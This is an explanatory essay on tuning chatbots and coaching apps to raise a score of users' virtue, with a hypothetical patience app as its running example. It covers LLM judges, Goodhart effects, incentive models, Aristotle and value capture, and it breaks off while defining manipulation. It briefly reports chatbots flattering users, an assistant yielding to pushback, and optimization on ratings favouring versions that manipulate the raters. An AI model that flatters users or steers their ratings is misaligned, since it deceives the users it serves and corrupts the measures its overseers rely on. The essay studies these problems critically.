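# Optimizing products for measured user virtue: performative compliance and manipulation

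## What a user-virtue metric is and why a product might be rewarded for raising one

A user-virtue metric is a number meant to show how virtuous a product's users are, or how much more virtuous they have become. The product might be a chatbot, a journaling app or a social network, and the virtue might be patience, honesty or kindness. Companies already tune such products to improve other numbers, mostly time spent, return visits and approval ratings. Some researchers argue that this makes chatbots flattering and users impatient, and they want software that helps people become better instead. Anyone who builds such software will need a way to measure whether it works, and the company can then tune the product to raise that measure.

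### Virtue and its signs

In virtue ethics, a virtue is an excellent and firmly established trait of character. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003) explains that such a trait covers what someone notices, feels and wants as well as what they do, and that it includes acting for the right reasons. A trader who avoids cheating because cheats get caught does not have the virtue of honesty, since an honest person avoids it because it would be dishonest. The honest person's concern also shows in the friends she picks, how she raises her children and which stories she finds funny. On this account, it would be reckless to credit someone with a virtue after one good act or even a run of similar ones, especially without knowing their reasons, and a product's logs mostly record runs of similar acts without the reasons.

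Virtue comes in degrees, so scoring it is not absurd in itself, but a score drawn from one setting may not carry over to another. Someone can be kind in most of life and unkind to strangers with a certain accent. Full virtue also takes practical wisdom, the ability to see what a situation calls for. A gentle reply may be the wrong one to a landlord who has ignored five requests to fix the heating, yet a metric that counts gentle words would score it highly. Any score therefore records signs of a virtue, which do not always reflect the trait itself.

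### What the metric can consist of

An app might coach people to write more patient replies. A user pastes in a message that annoyed them and drafts an answer. The app comments on the draft, the user revises it, and an LLM judge (a large language model that grades text or behaviour) scores it from 0 to 100. The company tracks the average score across all users.

The company could have measured patience in other ways. It could have asked users to rate statements about themselves. The Human Flourishing Program at Harvard, for example, describes good character partly as being able to give up some happiness now for greater happiness later, which a questionnaire can turn into such a statement. Questionnaires are cheap, but they depend on users' self-knowledge and candour. The company could instead have logged behaviour, such as how long users wait before answering a hostile message. Logs don't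 depend on what users believe about themselves, but a long wait may only mean that the user was in a meeting. The company could also have asked an acquaintance, such as a sister or a colleague. She sees the user in many situations, including outside the app, but she has to agree to take part, and loyalty or a grudge may bias her answers.

The LLM judge is tempting because it can grade every draft within seconds, but it adds errors of its own. *JaleesBench* (Kadous and Olsen, 2026), a test of chatbots as religious companions, had two leading models grade the same chatbot replies on a five-step scale. The two judges chose the same step 66% of the time, and one gave all eight systems higher scores, by an average of 0.22 on a scale from −1 to +1. Those judges graded chatbots' replies, not users' drafts, but a company that switched judges halfway through a year could likewise see its patience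 score jump because the new judge gave higher scores.

Published advice on evaluating AI coaches and companions recommends similar metrics. *Beyond Chat* (2025) recommends tracking engagement, progress in skills or confidence, self-reported stress and loneliness, and signs of dependency, such as users growing less willing to seek help elsewhere. None of these metrics measures virtue, although the dependency metrics would matter if users of a patience coach could no longer answer an email without it.

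### The optimization loop

A metric that sits in an annual report does little to a product. It starts to shape the product when the company uses it to choose between versions, which goes roughly like this:

1. The team picks a target score, meaning the particular measure that the product is rewarded for raising. For the patience app this is the average judge score.
2. The team makes variants. One version of the coach asks the user what the other person might be feeling, and another offers three ready-made opening lines.
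3. The app assigns users to the variants at random, an arrangement known as an A/B test, and records their scores for a few weeks.
4. The team keeps the variant with the higher average and drops the other.
5. The team makes new variants of the winner and repeats the test.

Training a model on the score automates the same selection. Usually, human raters compare two of the model's replies, and training makes replies like the preferred one more likely. A developer could replace the raters with the patience judge, so that training makes coaching messages like those that preceded high-scoring drafts more likely. This process keeps variants that raise the score, however they do it, even if nobody intends anything underhand.

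Developers may reward a product for raising a quick score, rather than for the slow change in character they care about, because the score is available sooner. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe this difficulty for well-being in general. The outcomes that matter arrive late and are hard to observe at scale, while training needs frequent feedback, so developers substitute signals they can collect at every turn. In their example, a user keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. The comforting answer wins each single comparison, but repeated over weeks it can delay an honest look at the situation.

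They describe three better signals, starting with the one that takes the fewest resources. The first is a set of markers that a grader can score on one reply, such as whether it invites the user to take another person's perspective. Psychologists would first have to check these markers against outcomes that matter. The second comes from models trained to predict from a partial conversation how it will turn out. The third compares whole conversations by what users report later, such as regret over a decision. They also mention potential-based shaping, which spreads a late reward over earlier steps without changing which behaviour earns the most in total. This speeds up learning, but somebody still has to specify the right goal. A company in a hurry will start with the signals that take the fewest resources, and a judge that scores single drafts takes about as few as any.

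### Four ways the average can rise

Suppose the patience app's average climbs from 62 to 70 over six months, with the same judge and grading instructions throughout. This can happen in four ways.

Users may have grown. Growth here means a lasting change in disposition that shows across situations, even when it isn't rewarded. A user who has grown is slower to snap at people on the phone, at dinner, and in messages the app has no access to.

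Alternatively, users may be complying performatively, which means doing what the measure rewards because it is rewarded, without having the disposition it is meant to indicate. People soon notice that drafts opening with "I can see why you'd feel that way" score well, so they type the line, collect the points and delete it before sending. Performing for points might also weaken the motives users already had. Researchers call this crowding out, when an outside reward displaces a person's own motive for an activity. A user who once held back out of concern for a friend might come to hold back for the points.

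The average score may rise because the product steers users toward behaviour that is easy to score. A coaching app will raise the average if it writes users' sentences for them, or if it prompts them to practise on mild messages from friends and never on a furious one from an ex-husband. Some of this steering is open and harmless, but some could be manipulation, provisionally defined here as influence that bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning instead of engaging it. For example, an app would be manipulative if it played on a lonely user's fear of disappointing "their" coach.

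The last possibility is that low scorers leave. Suppose 80 of every 100 users write drafts scoring 70 and the other 20 write drafts scoring 30, for an average of 62. If those 20 quit the app, the average becomes 70, which accounts for the entire rise even though nobody has changed. An A/B test can select for this, because a version that irritates short-tempered people into quitting will beat one that keeps them and helps them a little. Comparing only the users who remain hides the problem, and the company has no drafts to grade from those who left.

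In practice the four will occur together, and the company can't separate them using the average alone. Before anyone optimized for it, a patient draft may have been decent evidence of a patient person. When optimizing a measure weakens such a link, the result is called a Goodhart effect, and mathematical models can be used to work out when to expect one. Two checks help. A held-out measure tracks the same virtue, but neither the product nor the user is rewarded for raising it. One example is ratings from the user's colleagues that play no part in choosing between versions. A withdrawal test removes the score or reward and measures what behaviour remains. If patient replies disappear in the same week as the scores, growth was probably not the main cause.

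### Who proposes to measure users' growth

Tay, Vold and Anderson explicitly call for virtue-building software in *Psychological Sciences researcher*, a commentary that Purdue University published in December 2025. They complain that chatbots cater to impatience and self-flattery, and they want them redesigned to cultivate patience and empathy in users. For example, if a user has forgotten a friend's birthday, they want the chatbot to ask how the user feels about what happened and what a real apology involves before it writes one, instead of writing it in seconds as current chatbots do. They propose no metric, but Tay, who has a $3.5 million grant from the John Templeton Foundation, is studying the effects of conversational AI on well-being and character development, which is hard to do without measuring character.

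A more technical proposal followed in May 2026 from a team that includes researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI developers should aim at human flourishing as well as at preventing harm. It proposes that evaluation shift from the model's answers to the user's state, and that studies follow users over time to see whether an assistant helps them grow or makes them dependent on it. The studies would record mood and loneliness, as well as changes in autonomy, mastery of skills and resilience.

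Because such data are hard to gather on a large scale, they also want short-term markers that predict long-term flourishing. Some come from self-determination theory, a psychological account of motivation, and track immediate changes in a user's sense of autonomy, competence and connection to others. Another is a shift from impulsive desires to reflective ones, meaning what the user, on reflection, wants to want. The last is "scaffolded success", where the assistant helps someone finish a task and build the skill to do it alone later.

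These markers are candidates, and the proposal leaves open how well any of them predicts a person's character years later. Their stated purpose is to speed up feedback loops, so they risk becoming target scores. Laukkonen and colleagues acknowledge part of this risk, warning that training toward a single proxy for well-being may distort the flourishing it should serve. Scaffolded success looks like the most reliable marker, because checking it properly requires taking the assistant away and watching what the user can do. A feeling of competence is less reliable, because a flattering app can produce it quickly.

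The August 2026 paper on training signals, by the Purdue commentators and Harsh Kumar, asks AI providers to offer at least one opt-in mode optimized for long-term well-being, with outcomes such as less regret, steadier progress toward goals and better relationships. The mode would not target virtue itself, though another listed outcome, better self-regulation, is close to patience. Users who agree would answer follow-up questions days or weeks later. Providers would use the answers first for evaluation and, once validated, for training.

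Anderson and colleagues answer the objection that such a metric is too noisy and too intrusive by arguing that the alternative is optimizing for engagement that nobody audits. That is a fair criticism of engagement, but it doesn't make the follow-up surveys accurate, and people who quit a product in irritation seem the least likely to fill them in. Against the charge of paternalism (interfering with people or steering them for their own good without their agreement), they rely mainly on the fact that users opt in.

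### Benchmarks that grade the model instead

Several published tests sound like user-virtue metrics but measure something else. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Flourishing AI Benchmark, which put 1,229 questions to 28 language models and scored them on seven dimensions, including "Character and Virtue." The character questions are either multiple-choice items about moral scenarios, with fixed answers, or open "What should I do?" questions that LLM judges grade. The test involves no users. Even as a measure of models, the character score is hard to interpret because it varies widely with the type of question. The models averaged 32 out of 100 on the multiple-choice items and 87 on the open ones, and one small model, GPT-4o mini, scored 6 and 85.

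Scores also depend on the rubric. Skytland, Parsons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing*, cut the set to 807 questions and graded 20 models twice, once by broadly pluralist criteria and once by Christian ones. Scores were about 17 points lower under the Christian criteria. The paper argues that AI gradually forms its users' moral imagination, but its test grades only single answers to single questions.

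ImpactBench comes nearer to real use. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, drew 809 measures of assistant behaviour from 26 benchmarks and wrote three scenarios for each measure, each in a teenage and an adult version. They ran these on ten models, producing 48,540 six-turn conversations. Models showed the desirable behaviours in 68.7% of tests and avoided the harmful ones in 53.1%. They did worst on learning and skill development, where they avoided harmful behaviour, such as doing a student's thinking for them, only 16.3% of the time. Human experts agreed with the automated judge in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed, so the grading is reasonable. But another language model plays the user in each conversation, and it has no character to improve. The results therefore describe assistant behaviour that might plausibly help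 or harm people, but not how that behaviour affects them.

### The nearest thing to a product trained on such a score

Searches of research preprints turn up no product trained on a user-virtue metric, though a company could be running one without writing it up. The closest published case is the religious-companion test, which is based on the view that an assistant's effect on the people who consult it matters more than its own virtue. Kadous and Olsen wrote 140 scenarios from a classical Islamic collection on the virtues. In each, a user brings a dilemma and then pushes back once against the advice. Judges score each reply from −1, for harmful company, to +1, for counsel that leaves the user "better disposed".

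Ansari, an Islamic assistant in public use, scored +0.48 after users pushed back, and gave way most when they insisted or made it personal. Kadous and Olsen added an instruction to its prompt telling it to soften its manner if the user is hurt or insistent, but not to retract sound advice. On ten new scenarios, the drop in score under three kinds of pressure went from 0.42 to zero. On the full set, the score rose to +0.84, and they plan to use the new prompt in the live product.

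That is one full cycle of optimization, with a score about users' formation as the target. The fresh scenarios guard against a prompt that works only on the original 140. But the same two judges graded them by the same rubric, so they are not a held-out measure, and a reply that merely sounds steadfast and merciful to those judges would do well on both sets. Every user in the test was scripted, so nobody knows yet whether Ansari's real users act any better after the change.

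## Mathematical models of people and systems that respond to a score

Unlike the scripted users in the Ansari test, real users can change their behaviour to suit a score. Economists and computer scientists have modelled how people respond to being scored, and what happens when a system maximises a score. We can't learn from these models how common performative compliance is, but we can learn some conditions that produce it. The maker of a patience app could change some of those conditions.

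### Effort moves toward whatever earns points

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied jobs in which the employer can measure only some of the tasks. They start from a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills on the test. In the model, the opponents are right whenever the two kinds of teaching compete for the same hours, because a bonus affects where teachers direct their attention as well as how hard they work. Some people also cheat. In 1989, a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave her geography students answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating.

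The same thing can happen in the patience app. Suppose a user can divide 10 minutes a day between real practice, such as working out what the other person is worried about, and performance, such as typing phrases that the judge scores highly. A minute of practice earns 1 point and is worth 2 to her in itself, because she wants to be more patient. A minute of performance earns 3 points but has no other value to her. Each point brings her a reward worth w, such as a discount on her subscription. A minute of practice is then worth 2 + w to her and a minute of performance 3w, so she switches to performance when w exceeds 1.

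| Reward per point (w) | Worth of a minute of practice | Worth of a minute of performance | What she does | Daily score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 10 minutes of practice | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 10 minutes of practice | 10 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | Either | 10 to 30 |
| 1.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 10 minutes of performance | 30 |

As w passes 1, the score triples from 10 to 30 and practice falls from ten minutes to none. A company that tested w = 0.9 against w = 1.1 would see a much higher score for the second version and release it. The user's choice is also reasonable by her own standards. At w = 1.1, performing brings her 33 a day and practising would bring her 31, so she gains 2 by switching, even though she gives up practice that was worth 20 to her.

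The switch is abrupt because every minute of practice is worth the same. If the first few minutes were worth more than the later ones, she would still practice for those minutes and perform for the rest. The example also assumes practice is always worth 2 to her, although rewards may weaken a person's own motivation. If practice were worth only 1 to her, she would switch at w = 0.5.

At w = 0 she practises for the full ten minutes. People in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model also do some work for its own sake. In their example, a homeowner wants a contractor to be punctual, courteous and attentive to detail, but she can measure only his punctuality. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured qualities, the best contract pays a flat price with no bonus for finishing on time. Because the contractor does some work for its own sake, he is willing to divide his effort as she asks when there is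 no bonus, but with any bonus he puts all of it into meeting the deadline. Similarly, the app may do best by giving no reward for patience points. People who download a patience coach presumably want to practise already, so the argument suits them better than it suits most employees.

An unmeasured task can weaken or strengthen the case for rewarding a measured one. The best reward rate for the measured task depends on the expression B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂). B₁ and B₂ are the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. C₁₂ is how much effort on one task raises the cost of further effort on the other, and C₂₂ is how fast the cost of further effort on the unmeasured task rises as the person does more of it. If the tasks compete, C₁₂ is positive and the best reward shrinks, possibly below zero. If doing one makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the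 best reward grows. A patience score is therefore less dangerous if practising patience also makes good drafts easier to write.

### Goodhart effects in the patience app

A score can also go wrong when no user tries to exploit it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides Goodhart effects into four kinds: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

The regressional kind comes from noise and affects every inexact measure. If the measure equals the goal plus a random error, whatever scores highest probably had a lucky error as well as a high true value. Suppose the team tests 20 versions of the coach, and the true differences between versions are about as large as the random errors. On average, a version that scores 8 points above the mean is really only about 4 points better. The team has still found a decent version, but the measured gain is larger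 than the real one.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that the harm noise does depends on how often the errors are very large. If the errors follow a bell curve, the measure loses its value very slowly as selection gets stricter. If huge errors are common enough, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scorers, and stricter selection makes the outcome worse. As a rough limit for such cases, the paper suggests that even a measure that correlates 0.99 with the goal shouldn't be used to select less than about the top 14%. Capping a patience score at 100 limits the size of any error, but if one stock phrase lifts rude drafts to 98, the top of the range will still fill up with rude drafts.

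Extremal effects appear when optimization pushes a measure into a range where nobody has checked it. For example, psychologists might find that the judge's scores match colleagues' ratings well for drafts scoring between 40 and 80. If most drafts score above 90 a year later, the extra points may be going to people who concede everything, in which case the score has begun to measure fear of conflict.

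In the causal kind, the company changes the measure without affecting the virtue. Patient people tend to wait before answering a hostile message, so the company disables the send button for 60 seconds. Everyone then has to wait, so waiting time no longer separates patient users from impatient ones.

Adversarial effects occur when someone whose aims differ from the designer's responds to the measure, like a user who performs for points. One version, the cobra effect, is named after a story about colonial India, where the British authorities supposedly paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. Similarly, an app that awards points for calm replies to annoying messages gives users a reason to arrange to receive them. Two friends could insult each other and earn points for replying calmly.

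The four kinds often occur together but call for different remedies. Retesting the winning version on new users corrects for a lucky error but doesn't address the case of the two friends.

### Scoring rules that make practice pay

The company might try to write a scoring rule under which practice is the better choice. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, worked out when such a rule exists. In their model, a person divides a fixed amount of effort among several actions, which raise certain features. An evaluator sees the features but not the actions, and computes a score from the features.

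Suppose a student is graded on a test and homework. An hour of studying adds 2 to the input behind each grade. An hour of cheating adds 3 for the test alone, and an hour of copying adds 3 for the homework alone. Dishonesty raises either grade more per hour than studying does. But matching the effect of one hour of studying on both grades takes 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, 20 minutes more in total. A teacher who balances the weights on the two grades can therefore get the student to do nothing but study.

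In general, whether a scoring rule can induce the desired effort depends on a number κ, the smallest amount of effort that does at least as well on every feature as one unit of the desired effort. κ can't exceed 1, because the desired effort always matches itself. If κ is below 1, the person can get the same or better features with less effort of another kind, so no rule that rewards higher features will induce the desired effort. If κ equals 1, a simple weighted sum of the features is enough to induce it. A company that measures the wrong features therefore can't fix the problem by using a more sophisticated formula.

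The patience app fails this test. Twenty seconds of performance earn as much as a minute of practice, so κ is one third. The user in the ten-minute example practised at low rewards only because she valued practice for itself, a motive that Kleinberg and Raghavan's model leaves out. Suppose the company adds a colleague's rating to the score, and a minute of practice raises that rating by 1 while a minute of flattering the colleague raises it by 3. Replacing a minute of practice now takes 20 seconds of stock phrases and 20 seconds of flattery, which is still less than a minute. A third measure that needs its own 20-second trick makes the user indifferent, and with a fourth, practice takes less time than the tricks. Adding measures works only if no single trick raises several of them at once.

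Adding measures to the score also has a drawback that the model leaves out. Once the colleague's rating enters the score, it is no longer a held-out measure, so the company has to keep at least one other measure out of the score. According to Kleinberg and Raghavan, hiding the formula isn't a dependable alternative, because people can infer a good deal about it from the decisions it produces, and insiders will know more than everyone else.

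### Whether the measured behaviour causes the virtue

In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, the evaluator already knows which kinds of effort are worth encouraging. This is less clear when the goal is patience, because practicing calm replies may make people more patient, or calm replies may only reflect patience they already have.

*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) describes the same problem for a software company that favours job applicants with many open-source contributions. If contributing builds skill, applicants who contribute more in response become better engineers. If skill instead leads people to contribute, the extra contributions only make their applications look better. The company's old records can show the same correlation between contributions and skill in both cases.

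They define the improvement a rule produces as the average true quality after people have responded to it, minus the average before. If the difference is positive, the rule encourages improvement, and otherwise it encourages gaming. Because this is an average, a patience score that made most users slightly more patient and some less patient could still count as encouraging improvement. They also offer a version for people with given starting characteristics, which would be more informative here.

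Their main theorem is that designing rules that produce improvement is at least as hard as working out which variables cause which, because a general method for the first could be used to do the second. Records of past behaviour generally can't reveal the direction of cause, though experiments can. So the company can't find a good incentive just by analysing its collection of calm drafts more closely. It would have to vary how much people practise and see whether their patience changes on some other measure.

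However, a score can do good even if it rewards only a symptom. In an example from Miller and colleagues, a cause produces a quality, and a rule rewards only a sign of that quality. People still improve if raising the cause and the sign together is easier than raising the sign alone. If an angry user finds it easier to walk around the block and then write a calm reply than to fake one while still furious, a score for calm drafts encourages walks. But if the app offers ready-made opening lines, faking becomes the easier option.

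### Virtues left out of the score

Even users who sincerely practise patience may end up worse off, because patience isn't the only thing they value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a system that optimizes some of the features people value and ignores the rest, when all of them compete for limited resources. If the system reaches the best state by its own measure, every ignored feature ends up at its lowest possible value, because the system can lower any ignored feature still above its minimum and put the freed resources into one it optimizes.

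In their example, the designers of a content recommender care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the community's well-being, but they put only the first two into the objective. Overall value rises at first, then levels off and falls. It eventually falls whichever two features the designers choose.

They also prove a stronger result, which assumes that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Under that assumption, optimizing an incomplete objective can do arbitrarily large damage, provided that some ignored feature can fall far enough.

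Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, accepts the first result but objects to the second. In one example, happiness and beauty share a budget and only happiness is measured. Whether the starting point is 3 of each or 2 of each, maximizing happiness ends with about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. That is worse than the first starting total of 6, but slightly better than the second total of 4, because beauty can't fall below zero and so the loss is limited. The stronger result also doesn't apply to scales of value with a lowest point, although optimization can go wrong on those scales too.

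Neth proposes a simpler condition, which is that at least one feature left out of the proxy is above its minimum today, and any state that reduced it to the minimum would be worse than the present one. Where this holds, fully optimizing the proxy leaves people worse off than doing nothing.

For the patience app, the ignored feature might be candour. Users who learn to answer every provocation gently may stop telling people they are angry, or stop reminding a brother about the money he owes. Most people have some candour now, and a life with none would probably be worse however patient they became, so Neth's condition seems to hold. But the condition only concerns where optimization ends up, so it can't be used to predict how soon the harm begins. A company that made modest changes and then stopped might do only good.

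Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest holding the ignored features constant, or revising the objective regularly as different features come to matter most. Neth replies that both remedies require measuring things that designers left out because they were hard to measure. A less demanding approach, which Neth calls "chill optimization", is to optimize the proxy until overall value starts to fall, then stop and build a better one. This still requires someone to notice the fall, which the patience score won't show.

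### More cooperation, fewer cooperative people

*Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, November 2026) presents a model in which technology improves people's conduct while the disposition behind good conduct becomes rarer. The model has no score, but it separates what people do from what they are like, and the two are easy to confuse when measuring user virtue.

In one model, strangers meet in pairs and play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Some people are selfish. The others are conditional cooperators, who get extra satisfaction from mutual cooperation and will cooperate if they think the other person is likely enough to cooperate too. Nobody can tell which type the other person is. Everyone acts through an AI agent, either a "moral" one that can only cooperate or an unconstrained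 one that can cooperate or defect, and each person can see which kind the other has chosen.

In Ao and Wu's illustration, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Conditional cooperators also get satisfaction worth 3 when both cooperate. Without AI, cooperation requires at least half of the population to be conditional cooperators. With moral AI, more than a sixth is enough, because choosing the AI is a commitment that others can see and the user can't break.

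In a population that is 40% conditional cooperators, Ao and Wu's formulas imply that everyone defects and earns 1 without AI. With AI, 70% of the conditional cooperators choose the moral AI, and the other 30% cooperate whenever they meet one of its users. Conditional cooperators then earn 1.31 on average, but selfish people earn 2.12 because they can exploit anyone whose AI can't retaliate. Ao and Wu assume that whichever type earns more becomes more common over time, so the share of conditional cooperators falls from 40% toward about 17%. Use of the moral AI drops to zero along the way, and eventually everyone defects again. If nobody had introduced the moral AI, the share would have stayed at 40%.

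A count of cooperative acts would have shown an early success. But only the mix of people in the model changes, and no individual becomes more selfish, so the result isn't crowding out. The result also depends on materially successful types of people becoming more common in the population, and the model doesn't specify how many years this takes. It therefore gives little basis for predicting what an app would do to its users in six months.

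The result holds under some changes to the assumptions. The decline stops at a higher share of conditional cooperators if people can't always see which AI the other person uses, and at a lower share if the moral AI occasionally lets its user defect. Letting people refuse to deal with anyone using an unconstrained AI makes more difference. There is then an equilibrium in which everyone adopts the moral AI and selfish people lose their advantage, although other equilibria still favour them. A patience coach could apply this by teaching users when to walk away from people who exploit their patience, as well as how to stay calm with them.

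### What the models assume about users

These models assume that people calculate how to respond to the score. Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that they "behave rationally and optimally", and the user in the ten-minute example knows exactly what she will gain from each minute. Real users may have only a vague idea of how the judge works, or may not care about points at all. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) relaxes part of this assumption. People in that model may misunderstand both the scoring rule and which actions cause what, and they aim for a reasonably high chance of passing instead of the highest possible score, but they still weigh effort against reward. Ignorance could help or hurt the patience app. Users who don't know which phrases score well can't exploit them, but others may conclude that patience consists of those phrases and sincerely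 rehearse them.

The assumption is less of a problem in models of the optimizing system, because a company that keeps whichever version scores higher will drift toward the maximum even if nobody there works out which version would score highest. If the reward comes from users' ratings, the same process can favour versions that influence the users who give them. Researchers have tested this possibility by training language models.

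For a user-virtue metric, the most serious gap is that almost all these models hold each person's preferences fixed. The user in the example values a minute of practice at 2 both on the first day and a year later, whereas growth would change what she values. She might begin for the points and find after three months that practice is worth 4 to her, in which case she wouldn't switch to performance until w passed 2. Or the points might make practice worth only 1 to her. The model works with either value, so it can't be used to predict which is more likely. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do simulate an algorithm whose recommendations change its users' preferences, and over-optimizing becomes harmful there too, but their simulation is a deliberately simple one of content recommendation and includes nothing like a character trait.

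The models also require inputs that can only come from observing people. Whether a patience score encourages users to practice patience or just perform it depends on how much they value a point, how much faster they earn points by performing than by practicing, and how the reward affects the motives they already had.

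## Whether performed virtue counts, and when raising it is paternalism or manipulation

Suppose the patience app works about as well as its makers could hope, and users give up the stock phrases and deal calmly with real people for as long as they earn points. It would still be debatable whether they had become more patient and whether the company was entitled to change them. The second question depends on what users agreed to and how the app got its results.

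### Patience for the sake of points

In *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle gives the classic reason for doubting that conduct done for a score is virtue. He argues that the products of a craft can be judged on their own, so a well-built wall is good whatever the builder was thinking, but virtue also depends on the state of the person acting. Someone can therefore do what a just person would do without acting justly. To act justly, they must know what they are doing, choose the act for its own sake, and act from a "firm and unchangeable character".

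A user who answers a rude message calmly to collect points knows what she is doing, but she isn't choosing calm for its own sake. If she would go back to snapping once the points stopped, she has no settled character either. The LLM judge grades only the draft, so it applies the standard Aristotle reserves for the arts, where it is enough that the product is good.

Some users wouldn't meet even that standard. Aristotle doesn't count someone as a grammarian for writing a grammatical sentence by chance or at another person's suggestion. A coach that offers ready-made opening lines puts its users in the same position.

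Some users may care less about the discount than about proof that they are becoming better people. Similarly, Aristotle says that people who pursue honour want to be sure of their own goodness, so they seek honour from people who have practical wisdom and know them well. The judge, however, has only read the draft and doesn't know the user well.

### Practice that begins with a reward

Aristotle also gives the best reply to this objection. People become builders by building and lyre-players by playing the lyre, and in the same way they become just by doing just acts. A beginner doesn't yet have a settled character to act from. She acquires one, along with the habit of choosing just acts for their own sake, by doing them often. Aristotle doesn't expect beginners to have pure motives either. He says that lawmakers make citizens good by forming habits in them, and he describes punishment, which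 is a harsher incentive than a subscription discount, as a kind of cure.

So patience practised for points isn't yet a virtue, but it could lead to one, though only if users practise the right thing. Aristotle says that playing the lyre produces both good and bad lyre-players, and a user who types "I can see why you'd feel that way" for six months mainly gets better at typing it. She would need to practise what patient people do, such as working out why her sister is upset, or noticing her own anger before she starts to write. She would also need to practise on messages that really annoy her, since a mild note from a friend takes little patience to answer, and in Aristotle's account people become brave by how they act in danger.

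Her reasons would also have to change, until concern for her sister's feelings held her back without the points. Aristotle's sign of temperance is that a person abstains from a pleasure gladly rather than resentfully. The company could therefore ask whether calm replies have become satisfying or still feel like a chore that deserves a reward. The habituation argument doesn't guarantee this change, and crowding out would work against it. The best evidence on which effect is stronger comes from field experiments that withdraw rewards.

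It is also harder for an app to habituate its users than for a parent to habituate a child. A parent who praises a child for sharing usually praises less as the child gets older, and often notices if the child shares only when an adult is watching. A company that optimizes the average score has a reason to keep awarding points, because they help keep the average up. To habituate its users, it would have to phase out the points and accept that the score might fall.

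### When the score takes over

A user's reasons can also change in the wrong direction. In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) describes a relative's European holiday with two friends who wore Fitbits to count their steps. The friends skipped the opera because it involved too little walking, and cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached their daily step target. Nguyen doubts they ever decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship.

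Value capture, as Nguyen defines it, begins with a person whose values are rich, subtle or still forming. An institution or other setting then presents the person with an explicit version of some value, usually simplified or numerical. Capture occurs when that version, unmodified, comes to dominate the person's reasoning in that part of life. In a 2026 interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026), Nguyen says that technologies, like institutions, can present people with the simplified version.

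A user who complies performatively knows that points aren't patience and wants the points anyway, whereas a captured user sincerely treats the score as the measure of her patience, perhaps without noticing. In what Nguyen calls application capture, people still describe their values as richly as before but use the metric to decide whether they are living up to them. A user might give a thoughtful account of patience in a questionnaire and still check the app to find out whether she was patient today.

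Removing the reward doesn't necessarily prevent this. Nguyen's example is the Human Development Index, a United Nations ranking of countries by quality of life. The committee behind it published the ranking with a long report on its limitations. Governments largely ignored the report and became heavily invested in their rank, although no concrete reward depended on it. So even if a patience app attached no reward to its points, the points alone could still capture its users' values.

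Value capture and habituation both begin with an outside standard, and Nguyen doesn't object to that. A friend introduced Nguyen to jazz by explaining what was thrilling about it, and over the years Nguyen came to love it in a different way. Capture happens when people keep the standard exactly as they received it. Scored practice would therefore work as habituation only if users eventually outgrew the score.

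The company could test for this with cases where the better choice gets a lower score. With the landlord who won't fix the heating, a user who no longer needs the score would send a firm letter and accept a 40, while a captured user would soften the letter until the number went up. Someone other than the judge would have to decide which letter was better.

A single target also suits some people badly. Aristotle notes that if ten pounds of food is too much and two too little, a trainer won't automatically order six, because six may be too little for Milo, a famous wrestler, and too much for a beginner. Likewise, a man who flares up at everything needs to hold back more, and a woman who never complains needs to speak up sooner. A rubric that rewards gentleness pushes both toward saying less.

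Nguyen doubts that any institutional metric, even a better rubric, would be good to adopt as a personal value. Large organizations need measures that people with little shared background can apply and compare, so these measures leave out whatever depends on local knowledge. For example, England once measured land in hides. A hide was enough land to support an average family, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than in poor country, and only local people could say what counted as one. Acres are easier to administer from a distance, but they don't show how many people the land can feed.

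An LLM judge weakens this argument somewhat. Unlike a step counter, it can take context into account, and each user could tell it what patience means in her own life. However, the company also wants to compare averages across users and versions of the coach, which requires a common scale. Those averages become less meaningful as the company personalizes the scoring.

Nguyen thinks shared targets are worth their drawbacks for reducing carbon emissions or raising vaccination rates, but finds it harder to see the benefit of everyone pursuing the same definition of fitness or family life. People can also limit a metric's influence by asking every few months whether it still helps them pursue what they care about, and changing or dropping it if it doesn't. A patience app could prompt its users to do this, although some would then stop using it.

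### Flattery, shame and easy prompts

How the app raises the score also matters. Philosophers haven't agreed on a definition of manipulation. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) sorts most accounts into three rough groups, which treat manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure.

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator intentionally influences someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide, and the target isn't aware of the influence and couldn't easily become aware of it. Persuasion and coercion, by contrast, are open.

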